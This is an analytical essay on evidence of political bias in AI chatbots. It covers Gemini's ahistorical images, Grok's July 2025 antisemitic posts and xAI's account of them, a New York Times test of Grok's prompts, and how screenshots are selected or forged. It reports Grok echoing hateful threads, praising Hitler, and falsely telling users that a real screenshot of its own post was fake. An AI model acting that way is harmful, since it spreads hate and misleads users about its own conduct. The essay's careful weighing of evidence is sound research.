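The paper's headline numbers are an 11% fall in accuracy and a 182% rise in how far the diversity of the pictures departed from the real diversity. The second number sounds worse than it is. It is the average of four percentage increases for DALL-E 3, and the two biggest concern gender, where the departure was only 5 points to begin with and rose to 21. For race it rose from 19 points to 28 with one wording and 31 with the other. (The paper also prints identical gender scores for both models under one of the wordings, so one of those rows is probably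 a copying mistake.)

Even on the plain request, DALL-E 3 got the races present wrong about a third of the time. OpenAI's own hidden wording may have contributed to those errors, but image models are generally inaccurate about history. *Synthetic History* (2025) examined 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in different periods, generated by three models, and found modern objects in pre-modern scenes and implausible mixes of race and gender. A single inaccurate picture of the past is therefore weak evidence of a diversity instruction, while a run of errors in the same direction, as Gemini produced, is much stronger evidence.

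Wan and colleagues also tried to prevent the diversity wording from reducing accuracy. When a language model first retrieved Wikipedia passages about who had been present and added those facts to the request, DALL-E 3's racial accuracy rose to about 69%. This was higher than with the plain request, even though the diversity wording remained. Prompting the language model to reason step by step was less reliable. Its reasoning could correctly conclude that only men had taken part in an event and then include a plan to add women anyway.

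*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy and diversity trade off when a model answers one set of questions, each with a single correct group. If there are four groups to choose from and the model is always right, its answers to any given question cannot vary. If it is right 70% of the time, its answers can reach at most about 0.68 on a scale of evenness from 0 to 1. They can reach 1 only if the model is right a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing. The proof does not rule out a model that is accurate about a 1943 German soldier and varied about a person walking a dog, because those are different requests.

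Few models both vary race and gender when a prompt leaves them open and follow the prompt when it fixes them. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 60 short prompts, with 100 pictures for each prompt. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", left race and gender open, and the other forty, such as "pope" and "samurai", fixed one or the other. Only Adobe's Firefly showed a marked tendency to change what the prompt had fixed. Most of the others, including Imagen 3, the model Google used when it brought back pictures of people, produced too narrow a range for the open prompts. The best results came from having a language model decide which attributes to vary for each prompt and rewrite it accordingly, a context-sensitive version of the technique that outsiders blamed for Gemini's soldiers.

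### Ideological culture or botched correction

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that Gemini's errors came from an extreme left-wing viewpoint in a company whose culture was out of control, rather than from mishaps. He called for Pichai to resign. The refusals to draw white couples are the best support for his view, because they were one-sided and had nothing to do with history.

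Thompson also cited a text response in which Gemini refused to promote meat, and NPR reported an answer, shared by Musk, that called it difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin conceded soon afterwards that the company did not know why its model "leans left in many cases", though he said this was unintended and that rival models, including Grok, would also produce answers that felt far left. Critics also circulated old posts by Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* offered them as a possible explanation, but one manager's personal opinions are weak evidence of who wrote an instruction and why.

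The main evidence for a botched correction is that other companies made the same mistake. On March 1, a week after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Meta's image generator drew Black popes, a diverse group of founding fathers and, for "a group of people in American colonial times", a group of Asian women. Asked for professional American football players, it drew only women. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) then reported that Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. Adobe had trained Firefly on stock and licensed pictures and, unlike Google, had never been known for workplace activism. In May 2023, an Adobe customer had complained that Firefly kept giving him a diverse mix when he wanted an elderly white man for a comic.

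The images of Black Nazis also don't seem to serve any ideology. Robertson pointed out that the images of diverse senators erased a real history of race and gender discrimination, a complaint that progressives could make as easily as conservatives. Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing. In *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the staff responsible probably had not been given the resources to do the job properly in the time available.

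The results from Meta and Adobe make it unlikely that a culture peculiar to Google was needed to produce the historical errors. They don't rule out a weaker version of Thompson's argument, in which the whole industry worried about drawing too many white people and hardly at all about drawing too few. A clumsy instruction can explain the pictures, but culture might explain why nobody at Google tried the prompt "a white couple" before the launch, or why nobody acted on the result. Google has not published its testing records, which could settle this.

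The pictures did not measure the political lean of Gemini's text. One sentence in the instructions for drawing people could make a model draw Black Vikings even if its written answers on tax were centrist, and deleting that sentence would not change those answers. The answer about Stalin is more relevant because it is text, but it is only one answer.

### The case in the 2025 executive order

Seventeen months later, on July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings". The order does not name the model, but Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test* took this as an apparent reference to Gemini. @EndWokeness had posted the same three subjects.

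The order describes the pictures accurately, but its claim that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion) goes further than the evidence. Accuracy did suffer, but Google described a missing exception, not a decision to put diversity first. If the outsiders are right about the rewritten requests, the fault may not have come from training at all. The order also omits the comparable errors by Meta and Adobe and, as Gizmodo notes, the biases against people of colour that many models display.

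The order's binding rules are narrower than the example suggests. Federal agencies may buy only language models that put historical accuracy first and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". For other kinds of AI, which would include a pure image model such as Imagen 2, the order only tells the White House budget office to list factors that agencies should consider when deciding whether to apply the same principles. The rules would cover Gemini's language model, where the problem with the images probably began. Developers may build in ideological judgments if these are "readily accessible to the end user", and vendors can meet that requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. If Google had published its instruction to vary people's ethnicity, it might have satisfied the neutrality rule, but the images of Black popes would still have broken the accuracy rule.

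## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Fifteen days before Trump signed that order, Grok praised Hitler on X. Anyone could read the posts on Grok's account and see what was wrong with them without testing a second prompt or checking historical facts. The cause is much harder to establish. Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, published an unusually detailed explanation on July 12, and Musk posted a rather different one the same day.

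### From the announcement to the apology

X users can tag @grok in a post, and Grok replies publicly. Musk had been complaining about these replies for weeks. In June 2025 he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Their suggestions included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

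Within days xAI also changed Grok's system prompt. The company had promised in May to publish its prompts, after an unauthorised change caused Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. In the July version, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

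Accounts differ on whether xAI made this change on Sunday, July 6, or on Monday. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, dated it to Monday in an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By Tuesday morning users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right, and one had received a reply that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The press reported this ordinary complaint about political lean before it reported the Hitler posts.

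At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI released another change, to the code that prepares posts for Grok to answer. The worst replies came over the next 16 hours. Many were about a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, it named Steinberg and added "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. When asked what this meant, Grok wrote that people with such names kept turning up in far-left activism. Another user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler and, when asked why, recommended the methods of the Holocaust.

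Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. Other replies contained violent descriptions of sexual assault, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. Maginative reports that Poland said it would complain to the European Commission about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan.

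xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. Pacific on July 8. At around that time the Grok account had described the posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". Neither xAI nor Musk later gave that explanation, and a chatbot has no reliable way of knowing why it wrote something. About an hour later the account announced that xAI was deleting the posts. That night the line about "politically incorrect" claims disappeared from the published prompt, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*.

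On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and released a new model, Grok 4, whose launch he had already planned. xAI apologized and gave a technical explanation on July 12.

### Public posts, but no count

Anyone can forge or crop a screenshot of a private chat, but Grok posted these replies on a public website under its own name. Journalists at several outlets quoted the same replies, and xAI apologised for them, so there is no serious doubt that they were genuine. xAI deleted many of the replies, which are now mostly available as screenshots, but its apology makes it unlikely that those screenshots were forged.

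One such post is enough to prove a severe failure. The user who asked which historical figure should deal with "this problem" was probably trying to get the answer Grok gave. That would matter a good deal if the complaint were about political lean or unequal treatment, but it matters much less here because no wording of the question would make a recommendation of genocide acceptable. The users' wording still matters for working out the cause, since xAI and Musk both said that Grok had followed users too readily.

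Seventeen months later, nobody seems to have published the share of Grok's replies on July 8 that were antisemitic. xAI gave the duration of the fault but not the number of offending posts or the total number of posts. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times, but this covers only one phrase, with no total to compare it with. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), the largest public collection of Grok's replies, found no "identity attacks" by Grok in a sample of a million tweets from March to October 2025. It must have missed the July 8 posts because of deletion, thinner sampling in July or the detection software.

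The missing count would be more useful for identifying the cause of the failure than for judging its seriousness. If Grok wrote antisemitic replies in most of the hostile threads it joined, a general fault in its instructions would be the likely cause. If it wrote them in a few dozen threads out of many thousands, persistent provocation by a small group of users would explain more of the failure.

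### xAI blamed old instructions, Musk blamed the model

xAI traced the posts to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning code that adds to the text the model receives before it writes a reply. The company's full statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, says that the update of July 7 accidentally brought back a set of retired instructions. It lists eleven, most of them harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Staff then ran ablations, tests that take out one part at a time to see which part matters, and blamed three instructions. One was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The second was to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

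According to xAI, when a user wrote something hateful and tagged Grok, the model received the thread with an instruction to match its tone, and replied in a similarly hateful way. Grok's answer then became part of the thread, so the next reply presumably had something worse to match. Two of the three instructions have no political content and would probably have produced sympathetic replies in a thread of condolences.

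The worst posts fell within the 16 hours, which supports this account. So does xAI's statement that the fault affected no other service that used a Grok model. If the same model behaved normally everywhere else that day, the model alone cannot have been the cause. But xAI published no figures or transcripts from its tests, so outsiders cannot check the results.

Willison found that the line about offending people who are politically correct did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, which gives some outside support to the claim that it came from separate code. Anyone who read the published prompt to learn what xAI had told Grok was therefore missing some of the instructions that xAI considered most important.

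Most outside experts had only that incomplete record because they commented before July 12. Reichlin-Melnick wrote that the prompts Musk had added a few days earlier "turned it into an antisemitism machine". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond, and that making them more politically incorrect brings a flood of politically incorrect posts. Both were reasonable guesses based on the line that was public.

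xAI's later decisions suggest that the company did not think the published line was the main cause. It took the line out for the older Grok 3 but left a version of it in the prompt for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it still there after the apology. Grok 4 apparently did not repeat the outburst of July 8, which is some evidence that the line was not sufficient on its own, though Grok 4 was also a different model.

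The published line may still have contributed. xAI had presumably used the retired instructions before without a comparable incident. On July 7 they returned alongside a new prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims, and the combination could have been worse than either part. xAI did not discuss this possibility in its statement. Ablations that also removed the published line could have tested it, but xAI mentioned removing only the retired instructions.

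Musk's first explanation, that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated", is compatible with xAI's, but his second is harder to reconcile with it. On July 12 he posted that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI had said the cause was "independent" of the foundation model, the underlying language model.

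xAI was explaining why Grok's behaviour suddenly changed on one night, while Musk may have been describing the general difficulty of steering Grok between two extremes. If Musk was right about the model, deleting a few old instructions would stop the outburst but not remove whatever in the model made it possible.

Several facts suggest that the model itself contributed to the posts. None of the eleven revived instructions mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler, so the antisemitic material must have come from the model's training, from posts in the threads, or from both. Mahadevan noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. Axios reported that on July 5, two days before the faulty update, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and linked this to progressive content. In May it had called itself "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in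 the Holocaust. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some of the Nazi references on July 8 came without any prompting. An instruction to match the tone of a thread does not easily explain those.

These facts are weaker evidence than they seem, because other instructions may have influenced both replies. The May reply came within days of the unauthorised prompt change, and the July 5 reply came a day after Musk announced an improved Grok. Reporters who saw a single reply may also have missed hateful posts earlier in the same thread. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said after brief testing that "the latest version of the Grok LLM" was reproducing extremist terminology. But testers who see only the replies cannot tell a new model from an old model with new instructions.

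A fairly simple experiment would separate the explanations. Researchers would collect the threads that produced the worst replies, along with similar threads on other subjects, and run the same Grok model on them many times. Half the runs would include the revived instructions and half would not, and the published line would be varied separately in the same way. If the antisemitic replies disappeared whenever the revived instructions were removed, xAI would be right about the trigger. Giving the same instructions and threads to models from other companies would test Musk's explanation. If those models became rude but did not praise Hitler, something in Grok's training must have contributed.

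xAI says that it simulated the threads to check its repair, so it has done part of this work. On the public evidence, the revived instructions are the best explanation for why the outburst happened that night. They explain less well why it took the form of Nazi slogans, when ordinary rudeness would also have matched the tone of an angry thread.

Probably no one at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler the day before a major product launch. But the company had earlier instructed Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for bold and unconcerned with approval), and had just added the line about politically incorrect claims. The guideline that Tsirtsis and colleagues later found tilted Grok's notes on abortion posts used the same slang. xAI had repeatedly told Grok to be provocative, which probably made the accident worse.

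xAI kept that approach when it revised Grok's prompts. The new prompts told Grok to rely on its own "knowledge and values" instead of just repeating the prevailing opinion, and to treat both news outlets and X posts as biased, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

The name "MechaHitler" soon came back for a different reason. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quoted on July 15, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up the viral meme. If xAI is right, the answer came from search results about the first incident, though a screenshot of it would have looked like proof that the repair had failed.

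### The New York Times experiment with Grok's prompts

In July Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. According to WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer to the same question was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's. The sequence suggests that Musk ordered the change, but the screenshots cannot show what caused it. Two answers can differ by chance, and xAI could have changed the prompt, the model or Grok's search results overnight.

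In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, published in September 2025, New York Times reporters tried to isolate the effect of Grok's system prompt. They put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, effectively recreating older versions of the chatbot (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). They asked the questions repeatedly, according to the German technology site heise online (*Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*), and eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) puts the number of responses in the thousands.

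This design supports a causal claim because only the prompt changes, while the model and the wording of the questions stay the same, and repetition averages out random variation in the answers. If the answers under the May and July prompts still differ clearly, the prompt must have caused the difference. On X, by contrast, Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 partway through the events, and users asked different questions in different threads every day.

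One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which included the line on politically incorrect claims, it answered that data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In June, Musk had accused Grok of parroting the media on the same subject after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly.

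By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData. At most about six answers stayed the same. The Decoder's headline that xAI was systematically pushing Grok to the right fairly describes the overall direction but omits the many answers that moved left.

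heise online reports that the first update after Grok's Hitler posts moved its answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. This matches the changes to the prompt. xAI first removed the encouragement to be politically incorrect, then on July 11 added an instruction not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Grok's answer on the number of genders changed in the same way. The July 8 version called the number "potentially infinite", while the July 11 version called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. Answers that shift when xAI removes an instruction, and shift back when it adds a similar one, are better evidence of the prompt's effect than a single before-and-after comparison.

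The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that Grok's lean in the summer of 2025 came mainly from the instructions xAI's staff had written. It does not quite refute Musk's complaint about the foundation model, because he considers the other companies' chatbots left-leaning too and was presumably trying to correct a model that resembled them.

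Grok's answers moved left on the social questions, although Musk had said he wanted it to be less "woke" and no published instruction told it to move left on abortion. The prompts apparently had side effects that xAI either did not notice or could not prevent. A leftward answer from Grok about abortion therefore does not prove that someone at xAI wanted one, and a rightward answer about taxes would not prove intent either without the record of the prompts.

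Despite its timing, the Times experiment provides limited evidence about the Hitler posts. The reporters probably used the published prompts. If so, their versions of Grok lacked the instructions that xAI blamed, since Willison could not find the key line in that record. They also asked survey questions one at a time, without the hostile threads that xAI said Grok had imitated. Such a questionnaire measures political lean, and a chatbot could move several points to the right on business regulation without becoming more likely to praise Hitler. The Times showed that xAI's prompts could quickly change Grok's politics, which makes it more plausible that other instructions caused the posts, but it did not test those instructions.

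Outsiders can no longer run that test on the original models. According to a notice from xAI that Willison reproduced, Grok 3 and the July 2025 version of Grok 4 would stop working through the API on May 15, 2026. Researchers can still measure Grok's lean, as the Swedish team did when it found Grok to be the outlier, but tests of newer models with newer prompts cannot establish what happened on July 8, 2025. xAI could still clear up much of it by publishing its ablation results and the number of posts it deleted.

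## How screenshots are selected before the public sees them

Most of Grok's replies on X get very few views, whereas the tweet about ChatGPT and the Trump poem had 29 million. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) sampled 41,735 exchanges between Grok and X users from August to November 2025. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, three-quarters had no likes, and 95% had no reposts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median of 44 views among 169,137 replies from the spring of 2025.

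Users usually summon Grok into someone else's thread, a median of 7.8 hours after it began, when most readers have moved on. The posts that started those threads had a median of 39,304 views. A Grok reply therefore reaches a large audience mainly when someone reposts it outside the thread, and an answer from a private chatbot such as ChatGPT has hardly any other way to reach one. What the public knows about chatbots' politics depends heavily on which answers people choose to repost.

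### Who asks, and how many times

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, attempts to debate something made up 18.6% of requests from users who summoned Grok repeatedly, against 10.3% for users who appeared only once. Mei and colleagues classified about 19% of exchanges as attempts to get support for an argument. They also saw users attack Grok both as Musk's mouthpiece and as a captive of left-wing ideology, so people are looking for bias in both directions. Someone in an argument has a reason to ask again if the first answer is disappointing.

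A user who asks a chatbot the same question again may get the answer they wanted. After Israel's air strikes on Iran in June 2025, hundreds of X users asked Grok whether an AI-generated video of a bombed airport was real. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Grok's answers varied, sometimes from one minute to the next, between "likely shows real damage" and "likely not authentic". People on either side of the argument could have posted a genuine screenshot to support their view.

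Chance can also produce pairs of answers that look biased. Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of requests to praise a politician, at random, regardless of the politician. Someone who asks it to praise politician A and then politician B has a 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% chance of seeing it refuse A and praise B. If 100 people each try the pair once, the chance that nobody gets this result is 0.9525^100, or about 0.8%, so there is about a 99.2% chance that at least one of them will have a screenshot that looks like proof of bias against A. One person repeating the test would have a better than even chance of getting this result by the fifteenth attempt.

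The opposite result is exactly as likely. On average, about five of the 100 people will get a refusal for A and praise for B, about five will get the reverse, and about ninety will get praise for both and have nothing worth posting. If only one of the two mismatched results becomes famous, the difference must come from who took and shared the screenshots, not from the chatbot.

(The real poem case was probably not of this kind, since ChatGPT refused Trump again ten weeks later.)

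### What gets saved and what gets cropped

A user can steer a chatbot before taking the screenshot. In one exchange that Mei and colleagues describe, a user asked Grok to explain the idiom "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked how it applied to the people mentioned in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Anyone on X can scroll up to see the first question, but a screenshot that began at the second would leave it out. If the chat were private, readers would have no way to see the earlier messages. A user could also type an instruction such as "answer as an angry conservative would" and crop it out in the same way.

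Even public exchanges can disappear. Mei and colleagues could not retrieve 15% of Grok's replies when they went back for them after 48 hours. They checked some of the deleted replies by hand, and in most cases the user's question was gone too. People delete posts for many reasons, but a researcher who collects posts later cannot count the deleted attempts that produced nothing interesting.

### What people share

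No published study seems to have tracked how chatbot screenshots spread on social media, so the evidence on sharing comes from political posts in general. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word that referred to the other party or its politicians was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared. Words that referred to the poster's own side made no significant difference. The pattern was about equally strong for liberals and conservatives.

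That 67% does not apply directly to screenshots. In a conservative's tweet about the poem, "Trump" would count as a word for the poster's own side, even though the tweet accuses somebody else. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, measured hostility more directly by using a language model to label 62,118 Facebook posts for it. In early July 2024, hostile posts by conservative accounts got 43% more engagement than those accounts' other posts, and hostile posts by liberal accounts got about 47% more.

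After a gunman shot Trump, expressions of solidarity overtook hostility as the best predictor of engagement among conservatives. The same shift occurred among liberals after Biden withdrew from the election eight days later. A screenshot of a chatbot snubbing a candidate lets supporters express both solidarity and hostility, by rallying to the candidate and attacking a company that seems to favour his opponent.

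Moral outrage has a smaller effect, and estimates of it have shrunk. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, found that each word expressing both moral judgement and emotion was associated with about 20% more sharing. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, found a 15% increase in a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, and 12% when they pooled 27 studies covering 4.8 million messages. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that on Chinese social media the effect weakened or even reversed when the topic was a structural problem of government.

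Most of these results are correlations, and accounts that post angry material may differ in other ways from accounts that don't. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) provide some experimental support for a causal link in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, which found that moral-emotional wording affected people's intentions to share. Partisans who shared such messages came across as more committed to their own side but less open-minded.

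Still, an advantage of 12% or even 67% cannot explain the difference between twenty views and 29 million. A large following or a repost from Musk helps, and the platform's ranking also matters. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for 806 users in February 2023, the month of the poem tweet, with a chronological feed of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all the tweets it picked, hostility towards the reader's opponents was 0.24 standard deviations higher. The users said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

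In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in autumn 2024 and found that X tended to promote posts expressing values at odds with the users' own, especially for Democrats. Replies may explain some of this mismatch. The researchers point out that X's algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and that people often reply to things they object to. They have not tested this explanation experimentally. If it is right, people who reply to a screenshot to call it misleading help to spread it.

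Reporters usually see screenshots after this selection has happened. They can undo some of it by running their own tests, as Fox Business did with Alexa, but they rarely write about a chatbot that gave a dull answer. The finding in the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* suggests that their publishers have little reason to want such a story either.

### How much a screenshot should count

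Evidence supports a charge of bias to the extent that it would be more likely if the chatbot were biased than if it were fair. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 should multiply a person's odds that the chatbot is biased by ten, and a ratio of 1 should leave those odds unchanged, however shocking the evidence looks.

The fair chatbot refuses 5% of all requests, while a biased one refuses 90% of requests to praise A and 10% of requests to praise B. If 100 people each try both requests once on each chatbot, the average results are as follows.

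| Result | Fair chatbot | Biased chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses A, praises B | 4.75 people | 81 people |
| Praises A, refuses B | 4.75 people | 1 person |
| Praises both | 90.25 people | 9 people |
| Refuses both | 0.25 people | 9 people |

If someone decides beforehand to accept the result of trying the pair once, and the chatbot refuses A and praises B, that is fairly good evidence of bias. The likelihood ratio is 81 divided by 4.75, or about 17, so prior odds of 1 to 10 on bias should rise to 17 to 10.

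Suppose instead that he sees the same picture on X, posted by one of 100 people who tried. He learns only that at least one of them got this result. That was 99.2% likely with the fair chatbot and practically certain with the biased one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.01 and his odds should hardly move. He would learn much more if all 100 people posted their results, because the biased chatbot would give about 81 people this result and 1 person the reverse, while the fair one would give about 5 people each. But with the fair chatbot, the other 90 or so people would get two compliments and have no reason to post them.

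Repeated testing by one careful person is a good remedy. Suppose she makes the request 20 times for each politician, and the chatbot refuses 18 times for A and twice for B. A chatbot that refused 5% of requests regardless of name would essentially never produce this result. One that refused half of all requests, the rate at which chance produces the widest gaps, would show a gap this large against A about once in 11 million tests. The biased chatbot in the table is about 2.5 million times as likely as that one to produce this exact result. The ratio is so high partly because the biased chatbot's refusal rates match the result exactly, but a chatbot that refused 80% of requests for A and 20% for B would still be about 570,000 times as likely to produce it.

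Unlike a single pair, this evidence remains strong even if only the most dramatic result is published. If 1,000 people each ran the whole 40-request test on a fair chatbot and only the most dramatic result reached the public, the chance of a gap that large against A would still be only about one in 11,000. The tester has to fix the number of requests in advance and report them all, because stopping as soon as the gap looks impressive is also a way of selecting the result. Spreading the requests over several people's accounts would also help, since memory and personal settings can change the answers.

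### Forged screenshots and how to check them

Screenshots can also be forged. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results for everyone in the United States. Pictures of absurd answers spread within days, and some were fake. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a note that X users attached to one such picture. According to the note, the user @allgarbled made it with his browser's Inspect Element function, and The New York Times, which had cited the picture in its reporting, had to publish a correction.

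Ordinary browsers include Inspect Element, a tool for web developers that lets anyone change the text of a page as it appears on their own screen. A screenshot taken afterwards has the right fonts, colours and layout because only the words have changed, so studying the image closely will not reveal the edit.

In *AI Overviews*, Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots", including some that implied it had given dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and depression. The company urged people to check such screenshots by running the search themselves. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* describes a journalist who did this with readers' examples before writing about them. The check is sensible, but failing to reproduce an answer proves little. If a chatbot gives a certain answer 5% of the time, a checker would need 59 retries to have a 95% chance of seeing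 it. The company may also have fixed the fault before the retry. In a statement to the Associated Press, carried by Newsday, Google mentioned examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". These two groups are easy to confuse, but the second may well include genuine answers.

Chatbots can't reliably tell whether a screenshot is authentic. When an X user showed Grok a forged picture of a post by Musk, Grok answered that the post had probably existed and been deleted, and Musk had to deny it himself, according to Mediaite's *‘FFS!’ Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim*. Grok has also made the opposite mistake. In July 2025 it wrote a reply about Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that after the reply went viral and disappeared, Grok told users that the screenshot of it was fake.

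A link to a conversation is much better evidence than a screenshot. ChatGPT and several of its rivals let users publish a conversation as a page on the company's own website, where users cannot change what other people see with Inspect Element and the earlier messages are normally visible. A public post by Grok has the same advantage while it stays up, and a web archive can preserve a copy after it is gone. Neither a shared page nor a Grok post shows how many times the user tried before getting that answer, and a shared page usually leaves out the user's personal settings. Almost nobody adds the exact wording of the prompt and the number of attempts, though doing so would make the evidence more credible.

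### What a crowd finds that a test misses

Because screenshots are selected, they can't show how often something happens, but the same selection makes a crowd very good at finding faults. Before launching AI Overviews, Google tested it with typical searches and had staff try to provoke failures. It did not foresee "How many rocks should I eat?", a question that by its own account practically nobody had asked before the screenshots. The web had almost nothing serious on the subject, so the summary relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google conceded that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" and made more than a dozen technical changes after studying such examples.

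A fixed set of test questions is unlikely to catch faults this rare. Google said it found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million different searches that produced an AI Overview, though that figure covers harmful or obscene material and may not include every silly answer. Users also ask about current events, which a questionnaire written last year cannot cover. Users exposed Alexa's endorsement of Harris and AI Mode's lack of answers about the 2020 election, and the companies fixed both within days of the posts.

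Willison writes in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he had heard companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is that somebody will post an embarrassing picture. The term suggests that companies may fix embarrassing faults before slanted answers that look reasonable.

Strangers who repeat a viral request are also checking it, in some ways better than a laboratory would, because they use different accounts, devices and locations. But forty replies of "I got this too" under a screenshot can arise by chance. If 1,000 readers tried the same pair of requests on the fair chatbot that refuses 5% of requests, nearly fifty would get the result in the screenshot. Nearly fifty others would get the reverse, but they would have less reason to say so in that thread. A much smaller group can settle the matter if everyone in it reports.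 If ten strangers agreed beforehand to try the pair once each and post whatever they got, the chance of eight of them getting the viral result from the fair chatbot would be about one in a billion.

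## Political questionnaires given to language models

Researchers can avoid the selection bias of viral screenshots by choosing their questions in advance and reporting every answer. They most often do this by giving a model a political questionnaire written for people. The first such tests of ChatGPT appeared within weeks of its release, and many news reports that chatbots lean left are based on this kind of research. The tests measure only which way a model's stated opinions lean, because they don't ask it to write essays or summaries.

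### How an answer becomes a score

Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

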